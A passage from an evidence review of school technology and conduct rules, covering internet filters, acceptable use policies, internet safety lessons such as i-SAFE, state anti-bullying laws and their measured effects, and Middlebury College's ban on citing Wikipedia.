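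About 39% of adolescents had seen online sexual material in the previous six months, both with and without filters at home. Exposure to nudity, private parts or people having sex did not differ significantly. But 14% of adolescents in filtered homes had seen violent sexual images, compared with 7% in other homes. It is more likely that some parents turned on a filter after finding that their child had seen such images than that filters led teenagers to them. Parents reacting in this way could also hide a real benefit of filters in the other results. Przybylski and Nash called for a randomized trial, which would remove this problem.

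These are studies of homes. A school filter could do better, because staff control the device and a teacher may be able to see the screen. It could also do worse, because it does not cover a phone on its own data plan. The questions about nudity would also count health information and music videos, which a good filter might correctly allow.

*Parents' Survey* (Tutor, 2025) reports the most recent survey, a January 2025 poll of 1,001 American parents of children aged 4 to 18, all of whom used filters. J.L. Partners conducted it for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank where Tutor works. Of these parents, 17% said their child had come across pornography by accident while the filter was on, 15% said their child had found it on purpose, and 18% said their child could turn the filter off or get around it. The pollsters didn't question the children, so the true figures are probably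 higher. Because the poll included no parents who didn't use filters, it also can't show whether filters reduced children's exposure to pornography.

Tutor writes that 48% of the parents admitted their filter blocks obscene content rarely or only some of the time, but that total includes the 42% who said it works most of the time. Only about 6% chose "some of the time," and 51% said it always works. A more useful finding for schools is that 32% of the parents said their child could use unfiltered devices outside the home, most often at school or at a friend's house. Since nearly all schools filter their own computers, the devices at school were probably classmates' phones.

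### What students see at school

Common Sense Media's *Teens and Pornography* (2022) surveyed 1,358 Americans aged 13 to 17 in September 2022. Of the 73% who had seen online pornography, 41% had seen it during the school day, and 44% of those had seen it on a school-owned device. That is about 13% of all respondents, which matches the figure in Education Week (2023).

Almost all of those devices would have had a filter, so the filters let some pornography through. It is harder to say how much they blocked. The survey counted remote learning days as part of the school day, and its participants came from online panels, which may not represent teenagers in general. Far more teenagers had seen pornography somewhere than had seen it on a school device, but that could be because school filters worked fairly well or because teenagers preferred to use their own phones.

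*Adolescent Pornography Use and Dating Violence*, a study of mostly Black and Hispanic urban youth, found that 10% had viewed pornography in a public high school. Their state requires schools to filter, but some such state laws cover only school computers. Students also get around filters. *Filtering critics, issues in 3 countries* (Collier, 2009) describes a commentary in which Justin Reich, a former high school teacher, wrote that students readily shared ways to do so. In Collier's summary, Reich argued that filters affect teachers more than students.

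Zheng Yan, a psychologist at the University at Albany, tried to measure the effect of CIPA by comparing high school students, whose schools had to filter, with undergraduates, whose colleges did not. In *Do High School Students Benefit from the Children's Internet Protection Act?* (2010), Yan associated the law with less internet use at school but found no apparent benefit for students' knowledge of internet safety or their opportunities to learn about it.

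High school students and undergraduates differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of CIPA. Undergraduates are older, and many live on campus, so they would use the internet "at school" more than high school students even if CIPA had never passed. They may also know more about most subjects, since they went on to college. By the time Yan published, many undergraduates had attended filtered high schools, which makes them a poor stand-in for people the law never reached. A better study would have compared similar high schools that adopted filters at different times, but that would have been difficult because schools adopted them almost all at once.

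Yan's result on safety knowledge is still plausible, because filters do not teach students anything and CIPA did not require lessons on online safety until Congress amended it in 2008. In 2009, Jaeger and Yan still listed as an open question whether students' use of information had changed.

### Whether blocking helps students learn

The best evidence that blocking distractions might help students learn comes from Portugal, where the government connected schools to broadband in 2005 and early 2006. Belo, Ferreira and Telang (2011), in *The Effects of Broadband in Schools*, begin with a simple model. The school day has a fixed length, so an hour online replaces an hour of ordinary study. Students spend a share α of their online time learning and waste the rest. An hour of online learning is worth γ hours of ordinary study. The net effect of one hour online is then:

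γα − 1

Suppose online learning is one and a half times as productive as ordinary study (γ = 1.5), but students spend only half their online time learning (α = 0.5). They then lose the equivalent of 15 minutes of ordinary study for every hour online (0.5 × 1.5 − 1 = −0.25). If the school blocks enough distractions to raise α to 0.8, they gain 12 minutes instead (0.8 × 1.5 − 1 = 0.2). But if the filter also blocks useful pages and lowers γ to 1.2, the gain becomes a loss of about 2 minutes (0.8 × 1.2 − 1 = −0.04).

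Belo and colleagues compared schools' average scores on the national ninth-grade exams in 2005 with those in 2008 and 2009, and recorded how much data each school used. A plain comparison showed no relationship between broadband use and changes in scores, but schools that used more broadband might also have been improving or declining for other reasons. To account for this, the researchers used the distance from each school to the telephone company's nearest exchange. This type of connection gets slower with distance, which discourages use, and distance should be unrelated to how well a school teaches. They could then estimate how the differences in broadband use caused by distance affected scores.

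By this method, average broadband use lowered scores by 0.76 of a standard deviation by 2008 and by 0.67 by 2009. *Broadband in School*, the version published in *Management Science* in 2014, gives 0.78 for 2005 to 2009. The standard deviation here describes differences between schools' average scores, which vary less than individual students' scores, so these figures look very large beside most results in education research. In exam marks, the 2008 loss was about four points out of 100. The estimate is imprecise because distance alone explained only about 1% of the variation in broadband use.

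The researchers then phoned the staff in charge of technology and asked which sites their schools blocked. Of the 344 schools that answered, 48 blocked nothing and 25 blocked YouTube. In both 2008 and 2009, scores at schools that allowed YouTube fell about a third of a standard deviation, or nearly two points out of 100, behind those at schools that blocked it. Schools that blocked nothing also did worse than the others in 2008, but that gap had almost disappeared by 2009.

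This is the best evidence in favor of school filtering, but it has a serious weakness. The result for YouTube depends on only 25 schools, which chose their own policies and tended to be in richer and better-educated areas. Strict principals may have both blocked YouTube and kept better order in class. The researchers accounted for local income and education, but not for differences between principals, and they called the evidence suggestive. They also asked about blocking in the winter of 2010–11 and assumed that the policies were the same in earlier years.

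If the benefit was real, it came from blocking a distraction, and CIPA does not require schools to block distractions. The Portuguese results also date from a time when few ninth graders had smartphones, so a student who could not open YouTube on a school computer in 2008 had few other ways to watch it in class. Students with phones can now watch it without using the school's network.

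## Acceptable use policies and required internet safety lessons

Besides filters, districts use acceptable use policies and lessons on how to behave online, both of which depend on students' cooperation. An acceptable use policy is a set of written rules for the district's devices and network. CIPA, a federal law, requires the lessons and an internet safety policy, which many districts combine with their acceptable use policy.

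### What an acceptable use policy contains

*Setting Conditions for Success*, a 2026 guide from the Consortium for School Networking (CoSN), explains that district or school leaders write acceptable use policies and that the school board often approves them. Students, parents or both then sign. The rules can also cover a student's own phone or laptop. Under a model policy published by the ACLU (2016), students and parents must read and sign the policy before the student can use the school network, including its wifi. When teachers assign homework online, a family can't realistically refuse to sign.

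The most useful count of what these policies contain is in an appendix to *I-SAFE Evaluation* (Chibnall, Wallace and colleagues, 2006), a study of safety lessons. The study checked 13 policies from Kentucky, Nebraska and Oklahoma for nine elements.

| Element | Policies (of 13) |
|---|---|
| Using technology is a privilege, and misuse can lead to discipline | 13 |
| Technology is for educational use only | 12 |
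| Students may not share passwords and are responsible for all activity under their username | 11 |
| The school owns the technology and may monitor its use | 11 |
| Students must respect copyright and stay out of other people's files | 10 |
| The filter may miss some inappropriate material | 8 |
| Rules on installing software | 7 |
| Liability, or a duty to cooperate with investigations | 5 |
| Users pay any costs they run up | 3 |

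Seven of the 13 policies came from Fayette County, Kentucky, and its schools, so the counts can't represent the country. Still, every policy provided for discipline, and none of the nine elements covers what a student should do when something goes wrong online. CoSN considers such guidance one of the most important parts of an agreement and says schools often overlook it.

In the schools Chibnall and colleagues studied, minor violations usually led to a warning or a set period without computer access. Serious cases, such as deliberately looking for inappropriate sites, went to administrators and sometimes the police. Only three schools reported more than three serious cases during the study, and principals estimated that each serious case took one to four hours of staff time. Schools kept few records of minor incidents, and a district without such records can't tell whether its policy reduces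 misuse.

### One policy, clause by clause

CoSN reprints part of an unnamed school system's policy that lists 35 things users must not do and nothing they should do. The table sorts the first 18 clauses by main purpose.

| Clause | What users may not do | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Post hateful, threatening or defamatory content | Guide students |
| 2 | Post content that is offensive to people on any of 20 grounds, including race, "matriculation" and "source of income" | Guide students |
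| 3 | Commit a crime or create civil liability, including under export control and patent law | Protect the district |
| 4 | Use the network for pornography | Guide students |
| 5 | Incite violence, or harass, threaten or stalk anyone | Guide students |
| 6–7 | Spread viruses, junk mail or phishing messages | Protect the network |
| 8 | Breach security or try to get around it | Protect the network |
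| 9 | Get into another user's account or files | Protect the network |
| 10 | Impersonate any person, living or dead | Guide students |
| 11–12 | Slow the network down or keep others off it | Protect the network |
| 13–14 | Exceed authorized access or enter a system unlawfully | Protect the network |
| 15–17 | Disclose confidential information, or students' personal details and pictures, without authorization | Protect the district |
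| 18 | Break any other school policy | Protect the district |

By this count, five clauses guide students, eight protect the network and five protect the district. Some clauses serve more than one purpose. The ban on sharing students' pictures could teach a 12-year-old something useful, but its wording ("personally identifiable student information") suits an employee who handles records. A 12-year-old can understand clause 10 but could not tell whether a file breaks export control law. Clauses 8, 9, 13 and 14 prohibit much the same conduct. A lawyer would want that overlap to avoid gaps if the district has to punish someone, but it makes the list harder to remember.

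Other policies that CoSN quotes are more openly defensive. One disclaims "warranties of any kind, expressed or implied" for the network. Another threatens to end a student's access for breaking any provision, which would be hard to enforce in a school that assigns work on laptops. But some protective clauses do help families, such as an accurate warning that the filter may miss things.

CoSN recommends writing agreements as "I will" statements because "you can't practice not doing something." Its template for older students includes promises to check facts before sharing them and not to make deepfakes, which is one way AI rules are entering these documents. Schools would usually present such an agreement as guidance instead of board policy. This makes it easier to update but probably gives a principal weaker grounds for discipline.

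### Whether students find and read the rules

In September 2025, Ann Marcus-Quinn and Selina McCoy looked for the acceptable use policies of Ireland's 60 largest secondary schools, each with at least 999 students. They reported the results in *Rethinking Acceptable Use Policies for Smart Device Integration in Irish Secondary Schools* (2025), an article for the OEB education technology conference. They could not find or open a policy for six schools. Eight more schools had undated policies, one of which included rules on floppy disks. The other 46 schools had policies dated from 2011 to 2025, but some of those dated 2025 described practices more typical of 2020.

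CIPA does not apply to Irish schools, but they also have to keep their technology policies current. Webwise, a publicly funded service, gives them a free tool that generates a policy, so writing one is not the obstacle. Schools still have to revise the policy every year, and many apparently do not. Large schools probably have more staff for this than small ones, so policies may be more out of date nationally than they are in large schools.

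A policy that is easy to find may still go unread. *Acceptable Use Policies (AUPs)*, a thesis on British public libraries, reports that the UK residents surveyed rarely read these policies. Some thought they already knew the contents, while others were put off by the writing or presentation. Robinson and McMenemy (2020) analyzed the readability of library policies in *'To be understood as to understand'*. Students who sign a policy along with several other forms in the first week of school seem unlikely to read it more carefully than library users do.

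Research on students themselves is scarce. *The Influence of Language Choice in Acceptable Use Policies* (Lickteig, 2017) studied whether a policy's wording affects students' "locus of control," meaning how far they believe that their own actions determine what happens to them. That belief may or may not affect what they do online. None of these works tests whether students with an acceptable use policy behave differently from students without one. CIPA has made that comparison difficult in the United States because nearly every district needs a written policy. The nearest evidence is about homes. *Interventions for Children, Youth, and Parents to Prevent and Reduce Cyber Abuse* (Mishna, Cook and colleagues, 2009) cites research showing that children get around their parents' rules on internet use.

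### The duty to teach online safety

Virginia was the first state to require schools to include internet safety in all their instruction. Its legislature told the state superintendent to issue guidelines to school divisions (districts). In 2007 the state education department published guidance on the risks and benefits of the internet. The department also developed Internet Safety and You, a program for younger students.

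Congress followed with the Protecting Children in the 21st Century Act of 2008. Districts that receive discounted internet access through E-Rate must now certify that they teach students about cyberbullying and appropriate online behavior, including on social networks and in chat rooms. Jones, Mitchell and Walsh (2012), University of New Hampshire researchers who reviewed the lessons then in use, noted in *Evaluation of Internet Child Safety Materials Used by ICAC Task Forces* that the FCC had given schools no specific guidance on what form the teaching should take or how to choose materials. Unlike Virginia, the federal government therefore required the lessons without helping districts plan them, and a district could apparently comply by holding one assembly.

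Internet safety lessons were spreading before Congress acted in 2008, so the act does not account for all of the lessons that schools now teach. i-SAFE, a nonprofit program, had expanded into all 50 states by the 2003–04 school year, and police officers also visited schools. Jones and colleagues report that 47% of young internet users in a 2010 national survey had attended a safety program hosted by law enforcement in the past year, up from 21% in 2005.

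Jones and colleagues also asked 139 school staff how their schools taught internet safety. Of these, 56% said teachers covered it informally, 36% said the school used a specific curriculum, and 29% said an outside speaker came in. The staff were recruited through educational email lists, which probably attracted people interested in the topic, so the average school may have done less. Of 91 presenters from police task forces on internet crimes against children, 86% had given their latest presentation in a single session.

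### The i-SAFE evaluation

i-SAFE taught fifth to eighth graders five lessons on online citizenship, computer security, personal safety, predators, and copyright and plagiarism. Congress funded the program, and the research arm of the Justice Department paid Chibnall and colleagues to test it. They compared students in 12 schools that taught i-SAFE with students in six that did not. The final sample had 2,099 students, who took an online survey six times during the 2004–05 school year.

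Averaged over the nine months, students who took the lessons scored higher than the comparison group on all seven measures of knowledge, and they retained what they had learned. Fifth graders gained so much on general internet safety that they overtook the eighth graders.

The researchers also measured four kinds of behavior: taking risks online, trusting people met online, putting personal details in email addresses and screen names, and talking with others about internet safety. The lessons had no statistically significant effect on any of them.

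Chibnall and colleagues suggest that behavior had little room to improve because students in both groups reported little risky behavior from the start. Before the lessons, i-SAFE students already gave the safe answer about email addresses and screen names 81% of the time. This explanation is reasonable for trusting strangers, which hardly any students did. It does not explain why i-SAFE students talked about internet safety no more often than the others, since taking few risks would not have kept them from talking about it.

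The gains in knowledge are also somewhat uncertain. Schools volunteered, and principals helped decide which group their school joined, so the two groups may have differed from the start. On the general internet safety measure, answers ranged from "nothing at all" to "a lot," so students seem to have rated their own knowledge instead of taking a test. Lessons can raise such ratings by making students feel better informed.

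Teachers also delivered less than the program's designers intended. About half of the classes finished all five lessons within a week. The average lesson lasted 42 minutes instead of the planned 60, and teachers felt rushed in 72% of them. No class completed every activity, and teachers often replaced activities with lectures to save time. The evaluation therefore measured i-SAFE as schools taught it, not the full program.

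i-SAFE was free to schools and cost its developers about $4 per student in 2004–05, so money was not the main constraint. Teachers were short of class time, and 79% of those interviewed said they did not have enough to cover the material.

### Later and smaller evaluations

Mishna and colleagues searched for controlled studies of programs against online abuse and found only three that met their criteria, with a total of 2,713 participants in Canada and the United States. Students knew more about internet safety afterward, but most measures of risky behavior, including giving out their names, joining open chat rooms and emailing strangers, did not change significantly. If i-SAFE was one of the three, as seems likely, it supplied about three-quarters of the participants, so the review does little to confirm i-SAFE's results independently.

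Chibnall and colleagues describe two other studies on the same question. A Canadian evaluation of the computer game *Missing* followed 338 students in grades six to eight, who learned safety guidelines but did not significantly change their attitudes or risky behavior. Researchers in Lancashire, England, studied 1,369 children aged 9 to 16 and concluded that they knew the guidelines but did not clearly understand when and how to apply them in chat rooms.

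More recent evaluations mostly concern lessons from Common Sense Media. The London School of Economics studied them in British schools for the UK government in 2024. LSE's *Common Sense Digital Citizenship Curriculum Evaluation Report* describes an independent evaluation done in partnership with Common Sense Media. The researchers report in their summary that more than 200 children were better able to navigate the online world after as little as six weeks, as measured by quizzes and interviews. Children may still respond to a cruel message differently from how they say they would in an interview.

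*The Silo Effect*, an April 2026 conference paper, examined an adapted version of the same lessons, which four Connecticut middle schools taught to seventh graders during advisory periods. The researchers surveyed nearly a quarter of the students before and after the lessons. Students who rated their digital literacy higher also reported greater well-being. That link doesn't show whether the lessons improved either one, because confident, contented students may give higher ratings on both.

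Publishers also replace lessons faster than researchers can test them. Common Sense Media (2025) released a new curriculum for kindergarten through eighth grade, with lessons on AI, about a year after the British evaluation of the old one. i-SAFE's developers revised their lessons in both school years around the start of the federal study.

### Why students learn the rules but do not change

Most safety lessons assume that young people take risks because they lack information. Jones and colleagues argue that most teenagers already know that cruelty online is wrong and that sending a sexual picture is risky. Teenagers do these things anyway because they are angry, want attention, are in love, or see no other way to handle a strong emotion. More information about the rules does not help them handle these feelings. The long list of prohibitions in an acceptable use policy also assumes that students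 lack information.

Lessons can also misrepresent the danger. Many warn about adults who pose as teenagers, but Jones and colleagues report that most cases of online sexual exploitation involve teenagers who know they are meeting an adult and believe they are in a romance. Lessons also commonly advise students to tell an adult about anything uncomfortable, but the students in the most trouble online are often those who find it hardest to talk to their parents or teachers.

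Serious risk-taking is also rare enough that a study could easily miss a real improvement. That argument is weaker for everyday cruelty, which is more common. Jones and colleagues gave a pilot survey to 1,051 New Hampshire students in grades 6 to 10, and 24% said they had made rude or nasty comments to someone online in the past three months.

To find out what works better, Jones and colleagues reviewed 31 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many earlier ones) of programs against problems such as drug use, smoking and youth violence. The more effective programs followed a structured curriculum and taught a skill, such as how to say no to a friend. Students practiced the skill in role-plays and discussed it over several sessions that built on one another, with homework and later refreshers.

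Early smoking lessons explained the dangers and had little effect. Educators did better once they recognized that friends influenced whether teenagers smoked and taught students to resist that pressure. An equivalent program on cyberbullying might teach students to control their anger and refuse when friends want them to join in. This approach is still a hypothesis for online safety, since the evidence for it comes from other problems.

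The internet safety lessons of the time had few of these features. In *A Content Analysis of Youth Internet Safety Programs*, Jones, Mitchell and Walsh (2014) checked 16 lessons from four leading programs, including i-SAFE, and found role-playing in only one. None of the programs gave students enough time to learn. Most lessons stood alone, so a class might cover predators one week and passwords the next without practicing either. They questioned whether schools should teach internet safety separately at all, rather than include it in broader programs on bullying and relationships.

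Either approach would take time that schools have struggled to find. i-SAFE's five lessons totaled about three and a half hours. Chibnall and colleagues cite a national study of drug prevention in which the more effective programs gave high-risk young people at least 3.3 hours every week. The 2008 act set no minimum amount of teaching, so districts have to find those hours themselves.

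## State laws that made every district write a bullying policy

The 2008 act required districts to teach students about cyberbullying, but no federal statute deals with bullying as such (Congressional Research Service, 2013). States passed their own anti-bullying laws, beginning with Georgia in 1999 and ending with Montana in 2015, according to *The impact of anti-bullying laws on children's social-behavioral skills* (Sun and Zhao, 2025). Nearly all of these laws require each district to adopt a written policy. Ohio's AI law has the same legal form, so the bullying laws are its closest precedent. They also deal with online behavior, and researchers have measured their effects on students more thoroughly than those of filters or acceptable use policies.

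### What the laws required

*Analysis of State Bullying Laws and Policies* (Stuart-Cassel, Bell and Springer, 2011) reviews state bullying laws for the US Department of Education. Youth Today's summary of the review (2011) lists 46 states with such laws at the time. Of these laws, 45 directed schools to adopt policies and 43 defined bullying to some extent. States had also published 41 model policies. The Windy City Times (2011) reports that 36 of the laws covered cyberbullying.

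The laws differed most in what district policies had to require people to do. The Georgia example below comes from *Heterogeneous impact of anti-bullying laws on school bullying* (Ahmadiani, Valizadeh and colleagues, 2025), and the others come from *Do Anti-Bullying Laws Reduce Youth Violence?* (Sabia and Bass, 2015).

| Subject | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|
| Definitions | Oregon districts must define bullying and cyberbullying consistently with state law |
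| Records | California's education department must check whether schools document complaints and how they resolved them |
| Investigation | Massachusetts principals, or someone they choose, must promptly investigate every report |
| Penalties | Georgia students in grades 6 to 12 go to an alternative school after a third offense in a year |
| Training and communication | Connecticut schools must give staff a prevention plan, meet the parents of bullies and victims, and report verified incidents to the state every year |

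Stuart-Cassel and colleagues divided the laws into 16 components and scored each from 0 to 2. For its statement of purpose, a law got 0 if it did not prohibit bullying, 1 if it did, and 2 if it also explained its aim. Laws scored higher if they used "shall" instead of "may." Washington and New Jersey scored 30 out of a possible 32 points, and Minnesota scored 3. White, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Anti-Bullying Laws in the United States*, found that some states still leave the content of the policy entirely to districts.

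A Minnesota district could therefore comply by writing almost anything. The Massachusetts and Connecticut laws changed what staff had to do when a student complained. Before, schools could punish fights and threats, but a principal could also decide that a report was not worth pursuing. Under the stricter laws, the principal had to investigate and, in some states, also keep a record, call the parents or tell the state. The national evaluations compare state statutes, so they do not show how many districts were already taking these steps.

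States often gave districts no extra money for this work. When Minnesota considered a stricter law that required staff training and detailed reporting, the state's budget office estimated that the law would cost districts about $20 million a year. Sabia and Bass valued the crime that anti-bullying laws prevent at about $22 million for the average state, so a strict law would need other benefits to be clearly worth its cost.

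### Comparing states in a single year

Hatzenbuehler, Schwab-Reese and colleagues (2015), in *Associations between antibullying policies and bullying in 25 states*, matched the federal scores with answers from 63,635 high school students in 25 states to the 2011 Youth Risk Behavior Survey, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention coordinates every two years. Students in states whose laws had at least one of the 16 components had 24% lower odds of reporting bullying than students in states with none, and 20% lower odds of reporting cyberbullying. If 25% of students reported bullying in states with none of the components, 24% lower odds would mean that about 20% reported it in states with at least one.

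Three components of state laws were associated with less bullying both in person and online: a statement of the law's scope, a description of the prohibited behavior, and a requirement that districts develop and carry out their own policies. The LGBTQ Institute (2015) reported that local policies may help because districts can fit the rules to their own circumstances.

The comparison is much weaker than the number of students suggests, because only two of the 25 states had none of the components. One of them, South Dakota, had the study's highest bullying rate, almost 27% against an average of 20%. According to Sun and Zhao, South Dakota's law took effect in March 2012, after the survey ended, so the state had no law when its students answered. The state is also largely rural, and *Evaluation of Iowa's anti-bullying law* notes that bullying rates are higher in rural schools than in urban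 ones. Hatzenbuehler and colleagues adjusted for some differences between states, but adjustment cannot do much when the comparison group has only two states. Hatzenbuehler acknowledged that the study could not test cause and effect.

### Comparing states before and after their laws

Because states passed anti-bullying laws in different years, researchers can use difference-in-differences to study their effects. In *Anti-Bullying Laws and Suicidal Behaviors among Teenagers*, Rees, Sabia and Kumpas (2022) found that the laws reduced bullying, depression and suicidal thoughts, with the largest effects among girls and among students who identified as lesbian, gay, bisexual or questioning. They estimated that the laws cut the suicide rate of girls aged 14 to 18 by 13% to 16%.

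*The Effect of Anti-Bullying Laws on Youth Suicides* (Kumpas, Rees and Sabia 2019), an earlier version of the study, estimates that the laws reduced the share of high school students who reported bullying by 1.8 to 2.5 percentage points, or 10% to 13%. The girls' suicide rate fell by 0.34 to 0.47 deaths per 100,000, or 8% to 12%. In a state with 250,000 girls of that age, this would mean about one fewer death a year. The paper found little evidence of any effect on boys' suicide rates.

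The researchers also looked for effects where the laws should have had none. If girls' suicides had fallen because of a general improvement such as better mental health care, the rate should also have fallen among women aged 19 to 23, most of whom had left school. They report that this test supported their conclusion, and that deaths from other causes did not fall significantly among teenagers aged 14 to 18. These checks rule out many other explanations, but not a suicide prevention program that a state started in its high schools in the same year as the law.

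The bullying estimate draws on fewer states than the suicide estimate. The national survey did not ask about bullying until 2009, and 31 states had adopted laws by then, according to Churchill, Gyawali and Sabia (2024) in *Anti-Bullying Laws and Weight-Based Disparities in Suicidality*. The survey has no bullying data from before those states' laws, so the estimate describes only the states that adopted laws later.

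Researchers also disagree about when some laws began. Sun and Zhao date Virginia's law to 2005, while Sabia and Bass say its districts were not required to have a policy until July 2013. A study that uses the earlier date wrongly counts eight years as years when a policy was required.

The estimated fall in suicides, 13% to 16%, is surprisingly large next to the 10% to 13% fall in bullying. Both estimates could be right if the laws were especially effective against the most dangerous bullying, or if they also helped in another way. For instance, staff who investigate complaints may notice students in distress. Otherwise, the suicide estimate is probably too high.

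Churchill and colleagues used surveys going back to 1991 and found that the laws mainly benefited overweight and obese students. In this group, the share who reported attempting suicide fell by 0.8 percentage points, or 8.6%. Among students of healthy weight, about two-thirds of the sample, suicidal behavior did not change significantly.

All three studies use the same national survey, and Sabia is an author of each, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams with different data would be.

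### Which requirements seem to matter

Sabia and Bass give the most direct evidence on this question. They compared changes from 1993 to 2013 in fights at school, threats with weapons, and absences by students who felt unsafe. The typical law had no detectable effect on any of these, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out large improvements. The typical law did reduce bullying by 3.5% to 4.5%, which means seven to nine fewer bullied students in a school of 1,000. Laws that scored at least 21 points did better, with about 9% less bullying and 7% to 8% fewer students in fights at school.

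Strict rules on keeping records and letting students report bullying were associated with 13% fewer students getting into fights at school and 25% fewer being threatened with a weapon. Strict rules on investigations and penalties were associated with 9.5% to 12.4% less bullying. Model policies made no clear difference. Sabia and Bass found no effect on school safety whether or not the state had published a model policy, and laws without one reduced bullying about as much as laws with one.

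These results point to different requirements from those Hatzenbuehler and colleagues identified. Sabia and Bass's design is stronger because it follows states over time, but it can't separate the effects of individual requirements well either, because seven of the eight states with strict rules on records and reporting also had at least two other strict requirements. A safer reading is that laws with several strict requirements had more effect than laws with few, and that nobody knows which requirement made the difference.

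Churchill and colleagues found that strong laws were associated with a statistically significant drop in suicide attempts among overweight and obese students, while the estimate for weak laws was half as large and not significant. But suicidal thoughts and plans fell by about the same amount under strong and weak laws. Perhaps the publicity around a new law helps students even when the law is weak, or perhaps something else changed in those states.

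Evidence on naming protected groups in the law is mixed too. The Williams Institute's *Sexual Orientation Enumeration in State Antibullying Statutes in the United States* (2019) reports fewer suicide attempts in the 20 states whose laws name sexual orientation, but those states may already have been more accepting of gay students before they passed the laws. Only three states' laws name weight or appearance, so the gains that Churchill and colleagues found for heavier students mostly came without such wording. A 2017 study by Hatzenbuehler, which *Family and Educational Strategies for Cyberbullying Prevention* summarizes, found that naming groups did not narrow the gap in cyberbullying between heavier students and others.

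### Studies that found little or no improvement

*Anti-Bullying Laws and Youth Risky Health Behaviors* (Muratori and Sabia, 2020) estimated that state laws reduced bullying by 9% to 12% but did not meaningfully change drinking, smoking, marijuana use, risky sex or weight for the average teenager. Many public health researchers had argued that bullying drives students to these behaviors, so less bullying should have reduced them. Either the link is weaker than those researchers thought or the fall in bullying was too small to affect these behaviors.

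Sun and Zhao used teachers' ratings of elementary school children instead of the children's own reports. They found no overall effect on behavior or social skills. Children from poor families did improve, with self-control rising 0.12 points on a scale from 1 to 4. However, the researchers tested five outcomes in several groups, so this improvement could be due to chance. The data stop in the mid-2000s, and only 2% of the observations came from places with a strong law, so the results are weak evidence about the strong laws that did best elsewhere.

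Some researchers have found more reported bullying after a law. Ahmadiani and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Dasgupta in which cyberbullying laws were associated with an 11% to 17% rise, which Dasgupta attributed to the laws encouraging students to report. This is a problem for every survey in this field, because a law that teaches students what bullying is may lead more of them to say they were bullied even as bullying falls. Nikolaou (2017), in *Do anti-bullying policies deter in-school bullying victimization?*, used reports from schools instead and found up to 8.4% fewer incidents in states with laws. But school staff who want to appear compliant have a reason to record fewer incidents.

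A study of Georgia's bullying laws is weak evidence that stricter laws worked, and it shows how much estimates can depend on the method. Ahmadiani and colleagues analyzed 3.5 million survey responses from 2007 to 2016, during which the state tightened its law twice. They estimated that the 2010 version cut the share of students reporting bullying by about 9 percentage points and the 2015 version by another 20 to 31. Yet only 16% of students reported bullying before the 2010 law took effect, and the share rose to 22% afterward. A fall of 31 points is possible only relative to a steep rise that the model assumes would have happened without the law. Ahmadiani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison state, and the survey changed its bullying question in 2014 and again in 2015.

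### Whether schools do what the laws require

Bullying laws have some advantages over acceptable use policies. An acceptable use policy mostly lists what students must not do, while a strict bullying law mostly lists what adults must do after a complaint. A state can check whether a principal opened an investigation much more easily than whether a student read a policy. Bullying also has a victim who has a reason to report it, and whose parents will want to know what the school did. Teachers can often see it happen. And if a school ignores a report, a written duty to investigate helps the family complain to the state or, in some cases, sue.

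These advantages shrink when the bullying is online. A cruel message may go from one phone to another at night, and adults won't know unless a student shows them or monitoring software sends an alert. In 2011, only 13 states let schools act on cyberbullying that happened off campus. *The impact of online toxicity on the school ecosystem*, a 2026 review, reports that 48 states covered cyberbullying in some form by 2022, but cites a reduction of only about 1% in states with such provisions.

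There is also little direct evidence on enforcement. Sabia and Bass write of "strictly enforced" laws, but the federal scores measure the wording of a statute. If a district in Washington ignored its duties completely, the study would still count its students as living under strict enforcement. The National Academies' *Law and Policy* found few systematic evaluations of local or school policies, so most of the research links a state's statute to students' survey answers without measuring what schools did. A Dutch experiment that Churchill and colleagues describe suggests that what schools do matters. Bullying and depression fell in schools that ran an anti-bullying program, but the difference from other schools disappeared after the program ended.

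Massachusetts has one of the stricter laws, scoring 23, and it gives principals little discretion over whether to investigate. In the latest state survey, more than four in ten middle school students reported bullying, according to *Bullying Unchecked* (2026), a series by GBH News, part of Boston's public broadcaster. Its reporters found that administrators often broke the law by ignoring students who asked for help. *'Let Jason's story not be in vain'* (Burrell, 2026) also describes districts ignoring requests for help. Such reporting can't establish how common the failures are, and bullying might be worse without the law, but it does show that a clear duty to investigate is not enough if nobody checks that schools comply. In June 2026 the state's attorney general, Andrea Campbell, backed parents who want the state to do more, according to *Pressure mounts on state to beef up responses to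 school bullying* (Burrell, 2026).

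## Bans on citing Wikipedia

Teachers, academic departments and a few school districts made their own rules about Wikipedia, the online encyclopedia that volunteers write and edit, in the years after it opened in 2001. No legislature required them to. Some barred students from citing it, some told students not to read it, and some blocked it. The best-known rule came from a college history department, and much of the research on students' habits also comes from colleges, so this evidence is only a rough guide to what happens in school districts.

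### What Middlebury decided

Neil Waters, who taught Japanese history at Middlebury College in Vermont, noticed while grading final exams that about six students had made the same mistake. They had written that Jesuits supported the Shimabara Rebellion, a 17th-century uprising in Japan, although the few Jesuits in the country were in hiding. Cohen (2007) reported in the New York Times article *A History Department Bans Citing Wikipedia as a Research Source* that the students had picked up the claim from Wikipedia while cramming. Professors in the department had also been finding Wikipedia in the footnotes of papers for about a year, and many of the students who cited it said their high school teachers had allowed it.

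Waters proposed a two-part rule. Students were responsible for the accuracy of what they wrote and could not blame Wikipedia for errors, and Wikipedia was "not an acceptable citation, even though it may lead one to a citable source." In *Wikiphobia*, an op-ed for the campus newspaper, Waters recalled writing the rule in under two minutes and the department passing it in about three. He added that the department had never accepted general printed encyclopedias either. Only the first part of the rule addresses the mistake that prompted it, because students don't usually footnote exam answers.

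Some professors had wanted to forbid the site altogether. Don Wyatt, the department's chair, resisted, telling Jaschik (2007, *A Stand Against Wikipedia*) that he was "not in the business of promulgating unenforceable edicts." He also pointed out that many Wikipedia articles have good bibliographies. In an interview excerpted in History News Network's *Don J. Wyatt*, he said that the department encouraged students to use the site to find better sources. The department set no fixed penalties, but Wyatt expected a warning for one Wikipedia footnote and a lower or even failing grade for repeated violations.

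Wikipedia's representatives agreed with the rule. Sandra Ordonez, a spokeswoman, called it "a sensible policy" and recommended that students check what they read on the site against other sources. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, told Cohen that students shouldn't cite the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* either, but that he would have laughed at a rule against reading Wikipedia.

Many people heard that Middlebury had banned using Wikipedia, although the history department had only banned citing it. The New York Sun's headline was *Middlebury College Bans Use of Wikipedia*. Fox News' *College History Department* reported that history students could no longer use the site in preparing papers, then explained in the next sentence that they could consult it. Waters, who told the Associated Press that he used Wikipedia himself, received both hate mail and fan mail.

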